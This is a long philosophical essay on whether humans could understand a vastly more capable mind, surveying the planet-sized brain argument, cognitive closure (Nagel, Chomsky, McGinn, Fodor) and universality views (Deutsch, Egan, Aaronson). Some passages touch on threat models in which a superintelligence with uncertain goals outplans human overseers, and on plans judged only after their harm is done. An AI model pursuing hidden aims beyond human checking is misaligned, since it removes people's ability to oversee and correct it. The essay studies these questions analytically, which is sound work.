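# Could humans understand a far more capable mind? Animal comparisons, natural selection and the "planet-sized brain" argument

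## What the argument claims and what "understanding a mind" can mean

The planet-sized brain argument concerns the limits of human understanding. Some possible mind, it runs, stands to humans as humans stand to a sea slug, so humans could not understand it. People raise it mostly in discussions of superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task, because anyone who hopes to supervise such a system would seem to need some understanding of it. In steps:

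1. A sea slug cannot grasp a human mind.
2. Some possible mind exceeds the human mind by as much as the human mind exceeds the slug's.
3. Whether one mind can grasp another depends on the size of the gap between them.
4. Humans could therefore not grasp that larger mind.
5. People who cannot grasp a mind perhaps cannot oversee it either.

A related argument starts from natural selection, which produced human minds without understanding anything about them. Humans may likewise produce minds they cannot understand, particularly if they "grow" AI systems through training instead of crafting them. This contrast came up when Nate Soares, who warns of extinction from AI, appeared on Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025).

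Few people dispute the first step. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris maintains that animals will never understand human reasoning, jokes, irony or complex numbers. The magazine's writer mostly agreed, with an occasional exception for the family dog. A dog may well learn to tell when its owner is about to go out, but whether that counts as understanding the owner depends on what "understanding" means.

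The second step needs a scale on which the two gaps can be equal. Wait But Why's *Is there a ceiling on what our brains can understand?* describes one, an "Intelligence Staircase" with humans somewhere in the middle. In another episode of Clearer Thinking, Connor Leahy, who also warns of the dangers of AI, gave a physical reason to expect levels above ours. He said the human brain is limited in size and runs on about 20 watts, while machines face no such limits. But his conclusion was about power, which he illustrated with the fact that humans, unlike chimps, go to the moon. It doesn't follow that people couldn't understand a smarter system that could outdo them.

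Most of the disagreement is about the third step. If the slug fails to understand humans because the gap is large, the same reasoning applies to any mind far enough above ours. But if it fails because it lacks some capacity that humans have, a gap of the same size above humans need not have the same effect. The fifth step needs a separate premise about how much understanding oversight requires, since shareholders can dismiss a chief engineer whose drawings they cannot read.

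### Where the argument comes from

The argument has no established author, but the image of a giant brain appears in earlier literature. Noema's *Are We Accidentally Building A Planetary Brain?* describes a play by the London writer Lionel Britton about a synthetic brain "creeping over the world", in which people lose their autonomy and end up working like its neurons. Britton looked forward to this outcome, though some other forecasters imagined a planet-sized brain with dread. In the play, humans become parts of the brain, which is different from failing to understand it.

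The comparison with a lower animal also appears separately, with different animals. David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute uses a dog that cannot comprehend that the can holding its food comes from processed rock. The neuroscientist Nikolay Kukushkin, who studies sea slugs, reversed the comparison in Into the Impossible's *Are Cells Conscious?* He said that humans cannot imagine what a sea slug's thinking is like, any more than they can imagine a colour they will never see.

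### Six senses of "understand"

The argument's conclusion follows only if "grasp" keeps the same meaning throughout. Understanding a mind can mean imagining what it is like to be that mind, simulating it, explaining how it works, predicting its actions, knowing its aims, or checking its results. A sea slug facing a human presumably fails at all six. An amateur chess player facing a strong chess engine fails at some and manages others. Her example shows that someone can understand a more capable system in some of these senses but not others, though we cannot infer from it how people would fare against a mind superior in everything, because the engine outclasses her only at chess.

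The best-known treatment of imagining another mind is the philosopher Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). Nagel wrote that a creature has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that creature, for the creature itself. Most bats perceive the world by sonar, which resembles no human sense. A person can picture having webbed arms, catching insects in her mouth at dusk and spending the day upside down in an attic, but that tells her what it would be like for *her* to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. The more another creature differs from oneself, the less success one can expect in imagining its experience, although Nagel allowed in a footnote that the distance lies on a continuum and that people may partly understand quite distant species.

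The obstacle in Nagel's essay is the difference between minds, not the superiority of one over the other. Bats are no cleverer than people, and he found the same barrier between himself and a person deaf and blind from birth. He saw no comparable obstacle to human scientists learning bat neurophysiology, and he thought that intelligent bats or Martians might learn more about the human brain than humans ever will. Similarly, Kukushkin cannot imagine his slugs' thoughts, but he chose them because they are simple enough for a researcher to work out what a memory is in terms of cells and molecules. The amateur cannot imagine what it is like to be a chess engine, if it is like anything, but this does not hinder her at the board.

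One passage in Nagel gives the planet-sized brain argument more support. Transfinite numbers (the sizes of infinite sets) would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone before Georg Cantor discovered them, and people would have missed them only by accident. Nagel thought there may also be facts that humans could never comprehend, even if the species lasted forever, because the structure of the human mind does not permit the necessary concepts. This condition is called cognitive closure. But his case for such facts rests on the character of experience, and a further argument would be needed to show that they include the workings or plans of a larger mind.

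Simulating a mind means running its steps oneself. The amateur could in principle do this for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Kasparov wrote in The New York Review of Books that it evaluated 200 million possible moves a second. Working by hand at one move a second, she would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its play, and over a thousand years to reproduce a move on which it had spent three minutes. She would then have the move but might still not know why it was strong.

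Explaining how the engine works requires much less. A conventional engine looks ahead through possible lines of play, stops after some number of moves because time is limited, and scores the resulting positions with a rough formula for which side is better off. She can learn that much in an afternoon. Newer engines use neural networks for the scoring, so "explaining" the engine can mean two different things. People can describe the search and the training that produced the network, but they have far more trouble saying why the network scores one position higher than another.

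### Moves and outcomes

The amateur cannot predict the engine's next move. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that she could not do so even in principle while she remained an amateur. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) wrote that if she could say exactly where Deep Blue would move, she could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves herself. He called this Vingean unpredictability, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

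The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned the idea into a proof by contradiction in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. She could then make the same decisions, which would make her as smart as the superintelligence, and by definition no person is. The proof only rules out a person accurately predicting all of the decisions unaided. An amateur playing against a chess engine could predict many of its moves by running a second copy, without getting any better at chess. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy allowed that statistical prediction could do better than chance, and he distinguished unpredictability from unexplainability and incomprehensibility. For example, Deep Blue's developers could explain their machine but still did not know what it would play on a given turn.

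A system's unpredictability also depends on the domain it acts in. Even a perfect player can only draw at tic-tac-toe against a person who knows the basic strategies, because the game is small enough for people to play perfectly too. Yudkowsky pointed out that the novice who cannot foresee the chess program's moves still knows that it will not reach out and knock over the board. He expected prediction to be harder in richer domains, and considered the real world the richest. Surprise alone is poor evidence of a superior mind because, as he also noted, a system *less* competent than humans can surprise them if it searches among options they find hard to handle.

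The amateur can predict that she will lose. Yudkowsky developed this point in two posts from October 2008. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagined Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". An onlooker too weak at chess to tell the two apart can only guess the move that looks best to her, so in any given position she guesses the same move for either player. Her belief that Kasparov is the better player still has content, which is the probability she assigns to the class of final positions that are wins for him. A loss or a draw would count against that belief.

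His example is a friend driving him to the airport in a strange city. He can't predict which way the car will turn at any junction, and he doesn't need to know where the journey starts, but he is confident enough of the destination to get in. Ordinary forecasting runs a model forward from the present, as astronomers do with the planets. In this case, his model predicts the destination but not the steps in between.

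Readers of the post objected that this is nothing special, since a pinball's path is also hard to calculate and everyone knows that it ends in the hole. One reply was that the odds of each bounce are enough to work out where the pinball will finish, but the odds of each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to work out that he will win. A thought experiment in the other post, *Expected Creative Surprises*, supports this reply. In it, a program chooses its moves at random, using the probabilities an onlooker assigns to Kasparov's moves. She is exactly as uncertain about the program's next move as about Kasparov's. But the program will occasionally make a terrible move, and she should expect Kasparov to beat it, so her confidence in him must come from something other than her guesses about his moves.

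Another reader compared the airport drive to a thermostat, because one can know what the room temperature will be next week without knowing when the heating will switch on. This seems right. When a system adjusts its actions to reach a fixed result, an observer can predict the result without predicting the actions, as long as she knows what result the system is set to reach and that it is able to reach it.

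### Aims and results

Knowing a mind's aims is therefore a separate kind of understanding, and predicting outcomes depends on it. Yudkowsky could trust the car to reach the airport because his friend wanted him to catch the flight, could plan well enough and knew the city. If his friend had not wanted him to catch it, the planning ability and knowledge of the city would have been no reassurance. Similarly, if someone has secretly set the engine to let beginners win, the amateur's prediction will be wrong, however accurately she has judged the engine's strength. In chess she can usually ignore this possibility, because the rules define winning and the programmers built the engine to win.

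*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies the Deep Blue lesson to more capable AI and concludes that people might be confident about the outcomes a system will achieve while growing less certain how it will achieve them. That confidence is limited by how well they know the system's goals, which are often uncertain for AI systems in general.

People can check a result without knowing the aims behind it. When a chess engine delivers checkmate, an amateur can verify it in a minute, and even a very strong engine cannot fake one. Single moves are harder to judge. During the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, professionals thought AlphaGo was making mistakes. In remarks carried by the Future of Life Institute, Yudkowsky argued that where onlookers preferred one move and AlphaGo played another, the onlookers had misjudged one of the two. AlphaGo then lost the fourth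 game, which he said partly undermined his point. Onlookers could be sure of the final score, but they could not reliably judge individual moves or safely assume that every odd move was good.

The same division appears with inventions. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, people of the eleventh century are shown a sketch of an air conditioner, but nobody runs the machine for them or explains it. They would not recognise it as a good way to cool a house, because they lack the facts that explain why it works. If someone switched it on, they could feel the cold air. People may therefore be able to judge a plan only after seeing its result, which is of little help if the plan does its harm before then.

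Replies to the planet-sized brain argument fall into three main groups. Some people accept its conclusion that a large enough mind would be beyond human understanding. Others, including the physicist David Deutsch, hold that humans could in principle understand anything. A third group rejects the comparison itself. The psychologist Steven Pinker told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that "superintelligence" is not a coherent concept, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* denies that intelligence lies along a single line.

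## The view that much larger minds would be beyond human grasp

People who accept the planet-sized brain argument usually base it on the comparison with animals. Noam Chomsky, Jerry Fodor, Thomas Nagel and Colin McGinn all argued that the human mind has limits, reasoning from lesser minds or from the way minds are built. Their reasons are probably the best support the argument has. But they were mostly asking what humans can know about the world, so a conclusion about larger minds requires further steps.

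### Rats and prime numbers

Chomsky, a linguist, divides the questions that puzzle people into problems, which the human mind can solve even if nobody has done so yet, and mysteries, which it can never solve. Chomsky and Moro, in *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, illustrate the difference with a rat. Rats can learn some complicated mazes, but no one will ever train a rat to run a maze whose rule is to turn right at every prime number. A rat might learn by rote to turn right at the second, third, fifth and seventh junctions, but it could not know what to do at the eleventh, because it has no concept of a prime number and no training will give it one. Chomsky cites no experiment for this. He then asks why humans should be any different, unless they are "some kind of angels".

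In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, a talk at the Vatican, Chomsky (2014) argued that people have mental limits because they have mental abilities. He compared thinking to the growth of an embryo. The genes that let a human embryo grow arms and legs also stop it from growing wings, and without such constraints it would become a shapeless creature, moulded by the accidents of its surroundings. Chomsky expects that, in the same way, whatever inborn structure lets people arrive at quantum theory will close off other theories to them. He considers this a truism for anyone who regards humans as part of the organic world.

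What counts as a mystery in his sense depends on the species. Ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways humans cannot match without instruments, so the abilities of different animals do not form a neat ranking with humans at the top. He added that a differently structured intelligence might find our mysteries simple and wonder why we never see the answers, much as we do when we watch the rat.

Chomsky thinks gravity is a mystery that physicists have already encountered. Galileo and his successors held that they understood a phenomenon only if they could imagine a machine that would produce it through parts pushing on one another. Newton's gravity acted across empty space, which Newton himself called an absurdity. On Chomsky's account, scientists never overcame this difficulty and lowered their standard from understanding the world to understanding theories about it. The example is weaker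 than he suggests, because Einstein's theory of gravity later removed instantaneous action at a distance, although it did not bring back the pushing parts. Still, people could similarly have a theory that predicts a larger mind fairly well without feeling that they understand that mind.

He also answered David Deutsch, who holds that progress in explanation has no bound. He argued that something can be infinite and still have limits, as there are infinitely many English sentences but none of them is in Greek. He is correct that being able to have endlessly many ideas doesn't imply being able to have every idea, but this doesn't identify any idea that humans cannot have.

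### Fodor on learning

In *The Modularity of Mind*, the philosopher Fodor (1983) argued against the theory that a mind can be built from associations learned through experience. Associations reflect regularities in the environment, such as which things tend to occur together. But the environment does not seem to contain enough information to account for the mind's complex structure, so some of that structure must exist before learning begins. Fodor argued that this inborn structure limits the concepts a mind can acquire, and that a mind limited in this way will be unable to think certain thoughts. He called this "epistemic boundedness".

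The argument applies to any mind that learns through a definite structure, not just to a rat's. A planet-sized mind would presumably have such a structure too. It would then have blind spots of its own, which might include things that humans can understand.

Fodor was even more pessimistic about the study of minds. He thought some mental systems, such as those that process speech, are modules, special-purpose mechanisms that work largely in isolation. Thinking and forming beliefs do not appear to be modular, and he observed that cognitive science had made almost no progress on them. He suspected modules were the only part of the mind scientists had a serious hope of understanding. If he was right, a larger mind would be hard to understand for a reason that already applies to our own and has little to do with size.

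### People who never pass the age of nine

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel opposed the thesis that whatever exists must be something people like us could conceive. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) sets out Nagel's reasoning. He considered people whose mental age stays at nine for life. They can never understand some truths, for instance in mathematics, because they cannot acquire the concepts. He then imagined beings as far above him as he was above these people, and suggested that such beings might conceive of things that no one with human faculties could.

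This comparison is better than the one with the sea slug because a nine-year-old talks, asks questions and learns from the answers, so nobody can object that she hardly has a mind. If such people were the only ones on Earth and concluded that nothing exists beyond what they could conceive, they would be wrong, and they might never encounter anything that corrected them.

Edward was not persuaded by Nagel's case. He thought Nagel had explained why it is natural to believe in truths beyond human reach, but had not addressed the arguments against it from philosophers such as Donald Davidson. He offered a different example, in which a chess player resigns and a watching child asks why. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, and show this on the board. The child knows what a king, a move and a checkmate are, but cannot follow the demonstration, and tests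 show that the child never will. So a mind can have all the concepts in an explanation and still fail to understand it. A larger mind might reason entirely in terms that humans know, but at a length or intricacy they could not follow.

The Marginalian (2012) quotes a later passage in which Nagel again allowed that "our intrinsic cognitive limitations" may put the truth out of reach.

### McGinn's definition

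McGinn gave the idea its most exact form in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* He called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. A monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat cannot, and humans may be able to grasp things that a monkey cannot. McGinn wrote that minds are biological products and, like bodies, come in different shapes and sizes. He saw no reason to expect that the human mind is open to everything.

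To show how closure would work, McGinn described a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives, as the philosopher David Hume believed human minds do. Such a mind could never form the idea of an atom, so it could not grasp any theory that explains things by means of atoms. It might notice that ice melts and wonder why, but it would never find out. Atoms would still be real, just as the invisible parts of the spectrum are.

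McGinn used the definition to argue that humans cannot solve the problem of consciousness. He was sure that some natural property of the brain accounts for consciousness. But people who look inward find only their experiences, not what links them to the brain, and he thought that link was closed to them. He admitted that the long history of failure to solve the problem is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". One of his own examples supports this caution. John Locke thought that the true science of matter was permanently beyond human reach, but McGinn acknowledged that Locke now seems to have been mistaken.

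Fodor wrote in the London Review of Books' *Too hard for our kind of mind* that, on McGinn's view, we are either not smart enough for the problem or "smart in the wrong way", which may come to the same thing. The difference matters for the planet-sized brain argument. If people are not smart enough, then the smarter a mind is, the further it will be beyond their understanding. But if they are smart in the wrong way, the mind they cannot understand could be larger than theirs, smaller or the same size.

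### The inference they share

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, who criticise this tradition, trace it to a thought that Charles Darwin had in 1881. If the human mind developed from the minds of lower animals, he wondered, why trust its convictions any more than a monkey's? The modern version goes roughly like this:

1. Every other species has a mind that can never form certain concepts.
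2. Animals do not notice the concepts they are missing.
3. Evolution shaped the human brain too, mostly for practical problems in its immediate surroundings.
4. There are therefore probably concepts that humans can never form, and they may not notice the lack.

The second step makes the inference hard to refute. The rat does not know that its maze follows a rule it cannot learn. If human limits are like the rat's, people will not notice them either, so continued scientific progress is poor evidence that there are none. McGinn's own example, consciousness, differs because people do notice that they cannot explain it. Dennett (1991) objected on this ground in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, arguing that a monkey is not even baffled by electrons because it cannot understand the question.

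Vlerick and Boudry also set strict conditions for calling something closed to human minds. The limit must lie in the mind itself. Human ignorance of what is beyond the edge of the visible universe does not count, because no creature anywhere could observe it. The limit must hold in principle, which rules out things that people merely lack the time or interest to find out. It must also be complete, leaving people no way to arrive at the true theory. By this standard, a machine that its owners keep secret, or one that would take a thousand years to study, is not closed to human minds.

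The inference does make it likely that human understanding has limits somewhere, but it is weaker evidence that people could not understand a much larger mind. That conclusion also requires that the mind uses concepts humans cannot form, and that nobody could make sense of its behaviour without them. The first assumption seems plausible, because a mind with far more capacity than ours and a different origin could surely form a great many concepts, and it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had equipped humans to form them all. The second is more doubtful, since a dog can tell when its owner is about to leave for work without having the concept of a job.

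### The ladder in writing about AI

Writers on machine intelligence turned the comparison with animals into a scale. Robert Freitas proposed a numerical one in 1984 in *Xenopsychology*, an essay on alien minds. His "Sentience Quotient" is the logarithm of the number of bits a brain can process per second for each kilogram of its mass. Humans score about +13 and a Venus flytrap about +1. He calculated that the laws of physics limit the score to about +50. He compared conversation between humans and a being at the top of the scale to discussing Shakespeare with trees, and asked what such a being could have to say to us.

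Vernor Vinge made the comparison famous in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He argued that animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, while humans can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such trials at much higher speeds would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

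Vinge expected the minds that would be truly strange to us to differ from ours in kind, not only in speed. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. This doubt also weakens arguments from size, since more dog thought seems no more likely to produce human insight than faster dog thought.

People tend to picture intelligence as a scale with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. In a 2008 post, Eliezer Yudkowsky redrew it with these two almost side by side, the chimp and the mouse some way below them, and a great deal of empty space above. His reasoning was that all humans have nearly the same brain, so the differences between them look large only to other humans. Nick Bostrom used a similar picture in *Superintelligence* (2014).

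The picture supports the planet-sized brain argument less than it seems to. The argument is that if the village idiot cannot follow Einstein's papers on relativity, nobody could understand a mind a thousand times further away on the scale. But the village idiot fails to understand Einstein in only some senses of the word. He can tell that Einstein is hungry or cross, and may well be able to tell whether Einstein is lying about where he spent the afternoon. The scale also has no units, so nobody can measure the distance above Einstein or say what it would take to cross it.

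Tim Urban brought the ladder to a much larger audience in 2015, when he drew the Intelligence Staircase, from ants up to machines, in an essay on AI for his website Wait But Why. He wrote that a chimp can get used to skyscrapers but will never understand that people built them. He thought we could be just as unable to understand what a machine only slightly above us on the staircase was doing, even if it tried to explain.

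In 2023 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who writes The Intrinsic Perspective, argued, like Connor Leahy, that brains have physical limits that machines lack, such as the width of the birth canal. He expected artificial networks to keep getting smarter at ten, a hundred or a thousand times the size of a human brain, and he saw no evidence that the improvement would ever stop. He estimated that GPT-4, the leading system at the time, had about a trillion adjustable connections, against perhaps 100 trillion in a human brain. However, he concluded that larger minds would displace humans, as humans had displaced the giant sloth, and the sloths' displacement may have had little to do with their failure to understand people.

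The most prominent recent versions also concern power more than understanding. In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told an interviewer that anyone wondering what life is like when you are not the most intelligent species should ask a chicken. The same year, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people can expect to lose to a superintelligence without knowing how they will lose, as they can when playing a chess engine. This argument assumes that people cannot foresee a superintelligence's methods, which is a much weaker claim than that they could never understand them.

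### How large is planet-sized?

A sea slug has about 20,000 neurons and a human about 86 billion, roughly 4.3 million times as many. If the number of neurons were the right measure, a mind as far above ours as ours is above the slug's would need brain tissue with 4.3 million times the volume of a human brain. That tissue would fill a cube 18 metres on each side, about the size of a small block of flats. The Earth has about 8 × 10²³ times the volume of a human brain, so a planet-sized brain would be nearly 200 million billion times as large as this comparison requires.

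The table compares the three sizes, on the assumption that every part uses energy at the same rate as human brain tissue (about 20 watts per brain) and that a fast nerve signal travels at 100 metres a second.

| Brain | Volume in human brains | Power | Light crosses in | Nerve signal crosses in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 20 watts | 0.5 nanoseconds | 1.5 milliseconds |
| 18-metre cube | 4.3 million | 86 megawatts | 60 nanoseconds | 0.18 seconds |
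| Earth | 8 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ watts | 42 milliseconds | 35 hours |

Nobody could build the last of these out of brain tissue. It would use about 4 per cent of the Sun's entire output, and its surface would have to glow at about 27,000 degrees to shed the heat, roughly five times as hot as the surface of the Sun. The computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg examined more realistic designs in a 1999 paper on what he called Jupiter brains. He considered the limits on how densely and how fast matter can store and process information, and on communication speed, energy supply and heat removal.

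If a planet-sized brain ran on all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, it would have about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. At the efficiency of human brain tissue, that is enough power for the equivalent of more than 8 million billion human brains. About 117 billion people have ever lived. If they lived 30 years on average, the planet-sized brain could match all their brain activity in less than four hours.

Distance would make it hard for all this activity to form one mind. A part running at a billion steps a second would complete 42 million steps while a message crossed from the far side. Distant regions would have to work mostly on their own and exchange results, perhaps more like a civilisation than a single thinker. Large animal brains are organised in a similar way. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, a cow's brain has 100 times as many neurons as a mouse's, and the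 connections cannot keep up with that increase, so the brain groups its neurons into modules with few long links between them.

This doesn't make the planet-sized brain any easier to understand. Light crosses 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a region that wide could stay closely connected, and it would have more than 4,000 times the volume of the 18-metre cube. A person who studied only one such region would still face a ratio far beyond the slug's.

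### What a ratio of sizes leaves out

The ratio matters less if brain size is a poor guide to intelligence, and Scientific American gives several reasons to doubt that it is a good one. A cow's brain is more than 100 times larger than a mouse's, yet the cow is no smarter. An elephant's brain is 5 million times larger than a honeybee's, which is slightly more than the ratio of human neurons to slug neurons. The elephant is surely smarter, but the bee can find its way through mazes and landscapes about as well as many mammals can. Large animals use much of their brains to run their large bodies.

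Researchers have therefore tried to correct for body size. Among mammals, brain mass grows roughly as the ¾ power of body mass, so a muskrat that weighs 16 times as much as a mouse has a brain about 8 times as heavy. Human brains are 7.5 times as large as this rule predicts, dolphin brains 5.3 times, and ox brains only half as large. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth found that the number of neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, combined with the speed at which they signal, is a better guide to intelligence. A planet-sized brain would have far more neurons, but signals would take longer to cross it.

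Bigger brains also bring diminishing returns. Doubling the width of a nerve fibre doubles the energy it uses but makes its signals only about 40 per cent faster, and wiring takes up a growing share of the space. Someone who accepts the argument can fairly reply that these are problems with neurons, and that engineers can start again with different parts, whereas evolution has to work with the ones it has. So the biology shows that nobody can infer a machine's intelligence from its size, but not that a vastly more intelligent machine is impossible.

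Freitas's scale has the opposite fault. It divides by mass, and he noted that all animals with neurons, from insects to mammals, score within a few points of humans. The scale therefore shows hardly any gap between a person and a honeybee, although only the person can learn what a prime number is.

Even an accurate measure of intelligence would leave the third step of the planet-sized brain argument unproved. In less than four hours of sunlight, the imagined brain could match the activity of every human life, but people lived those lives, and other people understand a good deal of what they thought. A body of thought may be too large for anyone to get through even if a person could understand every idea in it. Vinge's dog illustrates the same point with a less capable mind. There is also no reason to think a sea slug would do any better in the prime number maze if its brain grew to 86 billion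 neurons but kept the same wiring. The slug more likely lacks a way of organising those neurons, and humans already have one that lets them learn about primes.

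## The view that human understanding has no ceiling in principle

If humans already have the kind of mental organisation that the slug lacks, a larger mind may add only speed and storage. People who hold this view usually compare minds with computers. Computers differ enormously in power, but all those above a fairly low threshold can carry out the same computations.

Computer scientists call this property computational universality. Given enough time and memory, a universal machine can run any computation that any other machine can. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that even a simple device can be universal. It reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a short table of rules. If the tape contains a description of another machine, the device will imitate that machine step by step.

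### Egan's notebook

The science fiction writer Greg Egan applied the idea to minds in an interview with the philosopher Russell Blackford for the magazine Aurealis. Blackford later posted part of it as *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). Blackford asked about the blows that science has dealt to human self-importance since Copernicus, and Egan replied that there was a limit to them. He believed humans had crossed a threshold that puts them on an equal footing with any other being capable of abstract reasoning.

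His example was a 1988 home computer, the Amiga 500. If he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day, it could do anything his 2008 iMac could do, except respond to outside events in real time. He suspected that "something broadly similar" was true of minds. Aliens with a billion years' head start might think faster and know more facts, but they would reason with the same general-purpose tools. Given enough patience and "a very large notebook", humans could come to understand whatever the aliens had to say.

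Egan's claim about the Amiga is standard computer science, but his claim about minds is a guess, and he presented it as one. In his example, the aliens are also trying to tell us something, and we use the notebook to follow their explanation, which is much easier than reproducing an alien's thoughts without help.

### Aaronson's slowed-down AI

Scott Aaronson gave a reason to think that a series of jumps in ability can end. In his 2008 blog post *The Singularity Is Far*, he wrote that he had real trouble with the notion that future AIs would be no more comprehensible to us than we are to dogs, or to snails. He compared it with a mistake someone might make about finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. A finite automaton can check whether a line of text contains an even number of brackets, but not whether every bracket in an arbitrarily long line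 has a partner, because it would have to remember how many were still open. A Turing machine can do both.

Although this jump might lead someone to expect another, nobody knows how to build a machine as far above Turing machines as Turing machines are above finite automata. Mathematicians can only define such machines on paper. Aaronson concluded that very fast minds might bring us to a point after which we could only understand history "by playing it in extreme slow motion".

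Aaronson made the claim more exact in 2012. He conjectured that for every AI that can physically exist, there is some number *k* such that a reasonably intelligent human could understand the AI perfectly well if it ran *k* times slower. He said *k* might be something like 10²⁰, which would stretch one second of the AI's thinking to about three trillion years. On the podcast AXRP in 2023, though, he said he saw no reason to believe that the human brain is the limit of intelligence under the laws of physics.

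The comparison shows that there could be a last jump, but not that humans have made it. One reader of Egan's interview objected that earthworms have neurons too, so by the same argument they should in theory be able to understand us. DragonGod, who defended a version of Egan's view on the forum LessWrong, accepted that an ant's brain is probably universal in Turing's sense, but replied that the ability to learn anything belongs to the software a brain runs, not to its neurons. This reply seems right, but none of the many results computer scientists have proved about universal machines shows which minds have the right software.

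### Deutsch's two claims

David Deutsch, one of the founders of quantum computing, treats hardware and software separately. He was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, an episode of his podcast, asked Deutsch why he expected AIs to be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. Together with his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), his answer gives this argument:

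1. The brain is a universal computer, so only speed and memory limit the programs it can run.
2. People can add speed and memory. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
3. No concept requires special hardware that humans could never have. Such hardware would just be another piece of brain, exchanging electrical and chemical signals with the rest, and an artificial device that computed the same signals could replace it.
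4. People are universal explainers, meaning beings that can create and understand any explanation.
5. Nothing that an AI or an alien can understand is therefore beyond people.

The first three steps concern hardware, and the fourth does not follow from them. A universal computer runs whatever program someone gives it, but an explainer has to come up with the explanation. Deutsch himself told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons. On his view, then, an ape probably has suitable hardware, yet it cannot explain anything.

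Deutsch defends the fourth step partly by arguing that the alternative is a kind of superstition. The forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces a passage in which he calls the idea that some other intelligence could understand things we cannot, even with the help of machines, "just another claim that the world is not explicable". He writes that if we are willing to believe in a realm that only superhumans can explain, we need never have abandoned myths like the Greek one in which Persephone's yearly stay in the underworld causes winter.

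Deutsch's argument is weak. The Greeks used Persephone to explain the seasons, but someone who thinks human understanding may have limits isn't using those limits to explain anything. A world that only superhumans could explain would still be explicable. Deutsch's conclusion follows only if humans can explain everything that is explicable, which is what he set out to show.

His other argument is that the attributes that make someone a person all seem to have arrived in humans in one jump. He knows of no plausible argument that they come in different levels, though he assumes this only tentatively. In the book he compares such jumps to the invention of numerals that can express arbitrarily large numbers. But something can be universal over one range and still not cover a larger one. A commenter on DragonGod's post pointed out that a system for writing every whole number may still be unable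 to write fractions, and that mathematicians have kept extending the number system.

Patel tried to show that creativity comes in degrees. He described a cat that climbs onto a worktop and jumps onto a door handle to open the door, without having seen another cat do it. If the cat has a limited form of creativity, he suggested, ours may be limited too. Deutsch credited the cat's success to sophisticated programs in its genes. A wolf chasing a rabbit dodges trees it has never seen before, he said, but another wolf would do the same in the same circumstances, and no wolf can tell a story about a chase. Even if Deutsch is right about cats and wolves, this does little to support his case, because humans could surpass wolves and still be surpassed by some other mind.

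Deutsch thinks an AI with this ability would be a person. In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he urged people to leave such AIs free to form their own conjectures. The editor of the book containing the essay remarked that several other contributors would consider this dangerous.

### The Chinese room

The writer Gwern Branwen objected to Egan that a human who emulated a superintelligence step by step, over millions or billions of years, would still not understand it. He was drawing on a thought experiment, published by the philosopher John Searle in 1980, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the ones the book prescribes, and passes them back. The book is so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, but he doesn't know what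 they mean.

Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. A common reply is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system, including the book and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still would not know any Chinese.

Branwen's objection holds whether or not the system understands Chinese. People who say that it does say so because they agree that the man does not. Aaronson calls Searle's position a "philosophical dead-end", but rejecting it does not support his own conjecture about *k*. Slowing an AI down gives a person time to carry out its steps, but carrying them out is not enough for her to understand them.

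Deutsch quoted Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was. One commenter on the Deutsch extracts replied that the pencil helps because the important results end up back in Einstein's head, where he can reason with them. The commenter thought that he himself could have learned as a small child to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, and so could have performed any computation. But he would have had no idea why he was doing it, and could not have worked out a step he had forgotten.

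Another commenter gave the example of the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that its value for the inputs 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits. He thought that with infinite time and an infinite notebook he could compute it for 5 and 5, but that he would not understand the result in the sense of being able to tell himself a story about it.

If understanding a mind means simulating it, universality guarantees that humans could understand any computable mind, given unlimited time and paper, but not that they could explain the mind or know its aims. Egan's claim is less vulnerable to this objection than Aaronson's because Egan's aliens do the explaining, but it depends on the aliens having an explanation that humans can follow.

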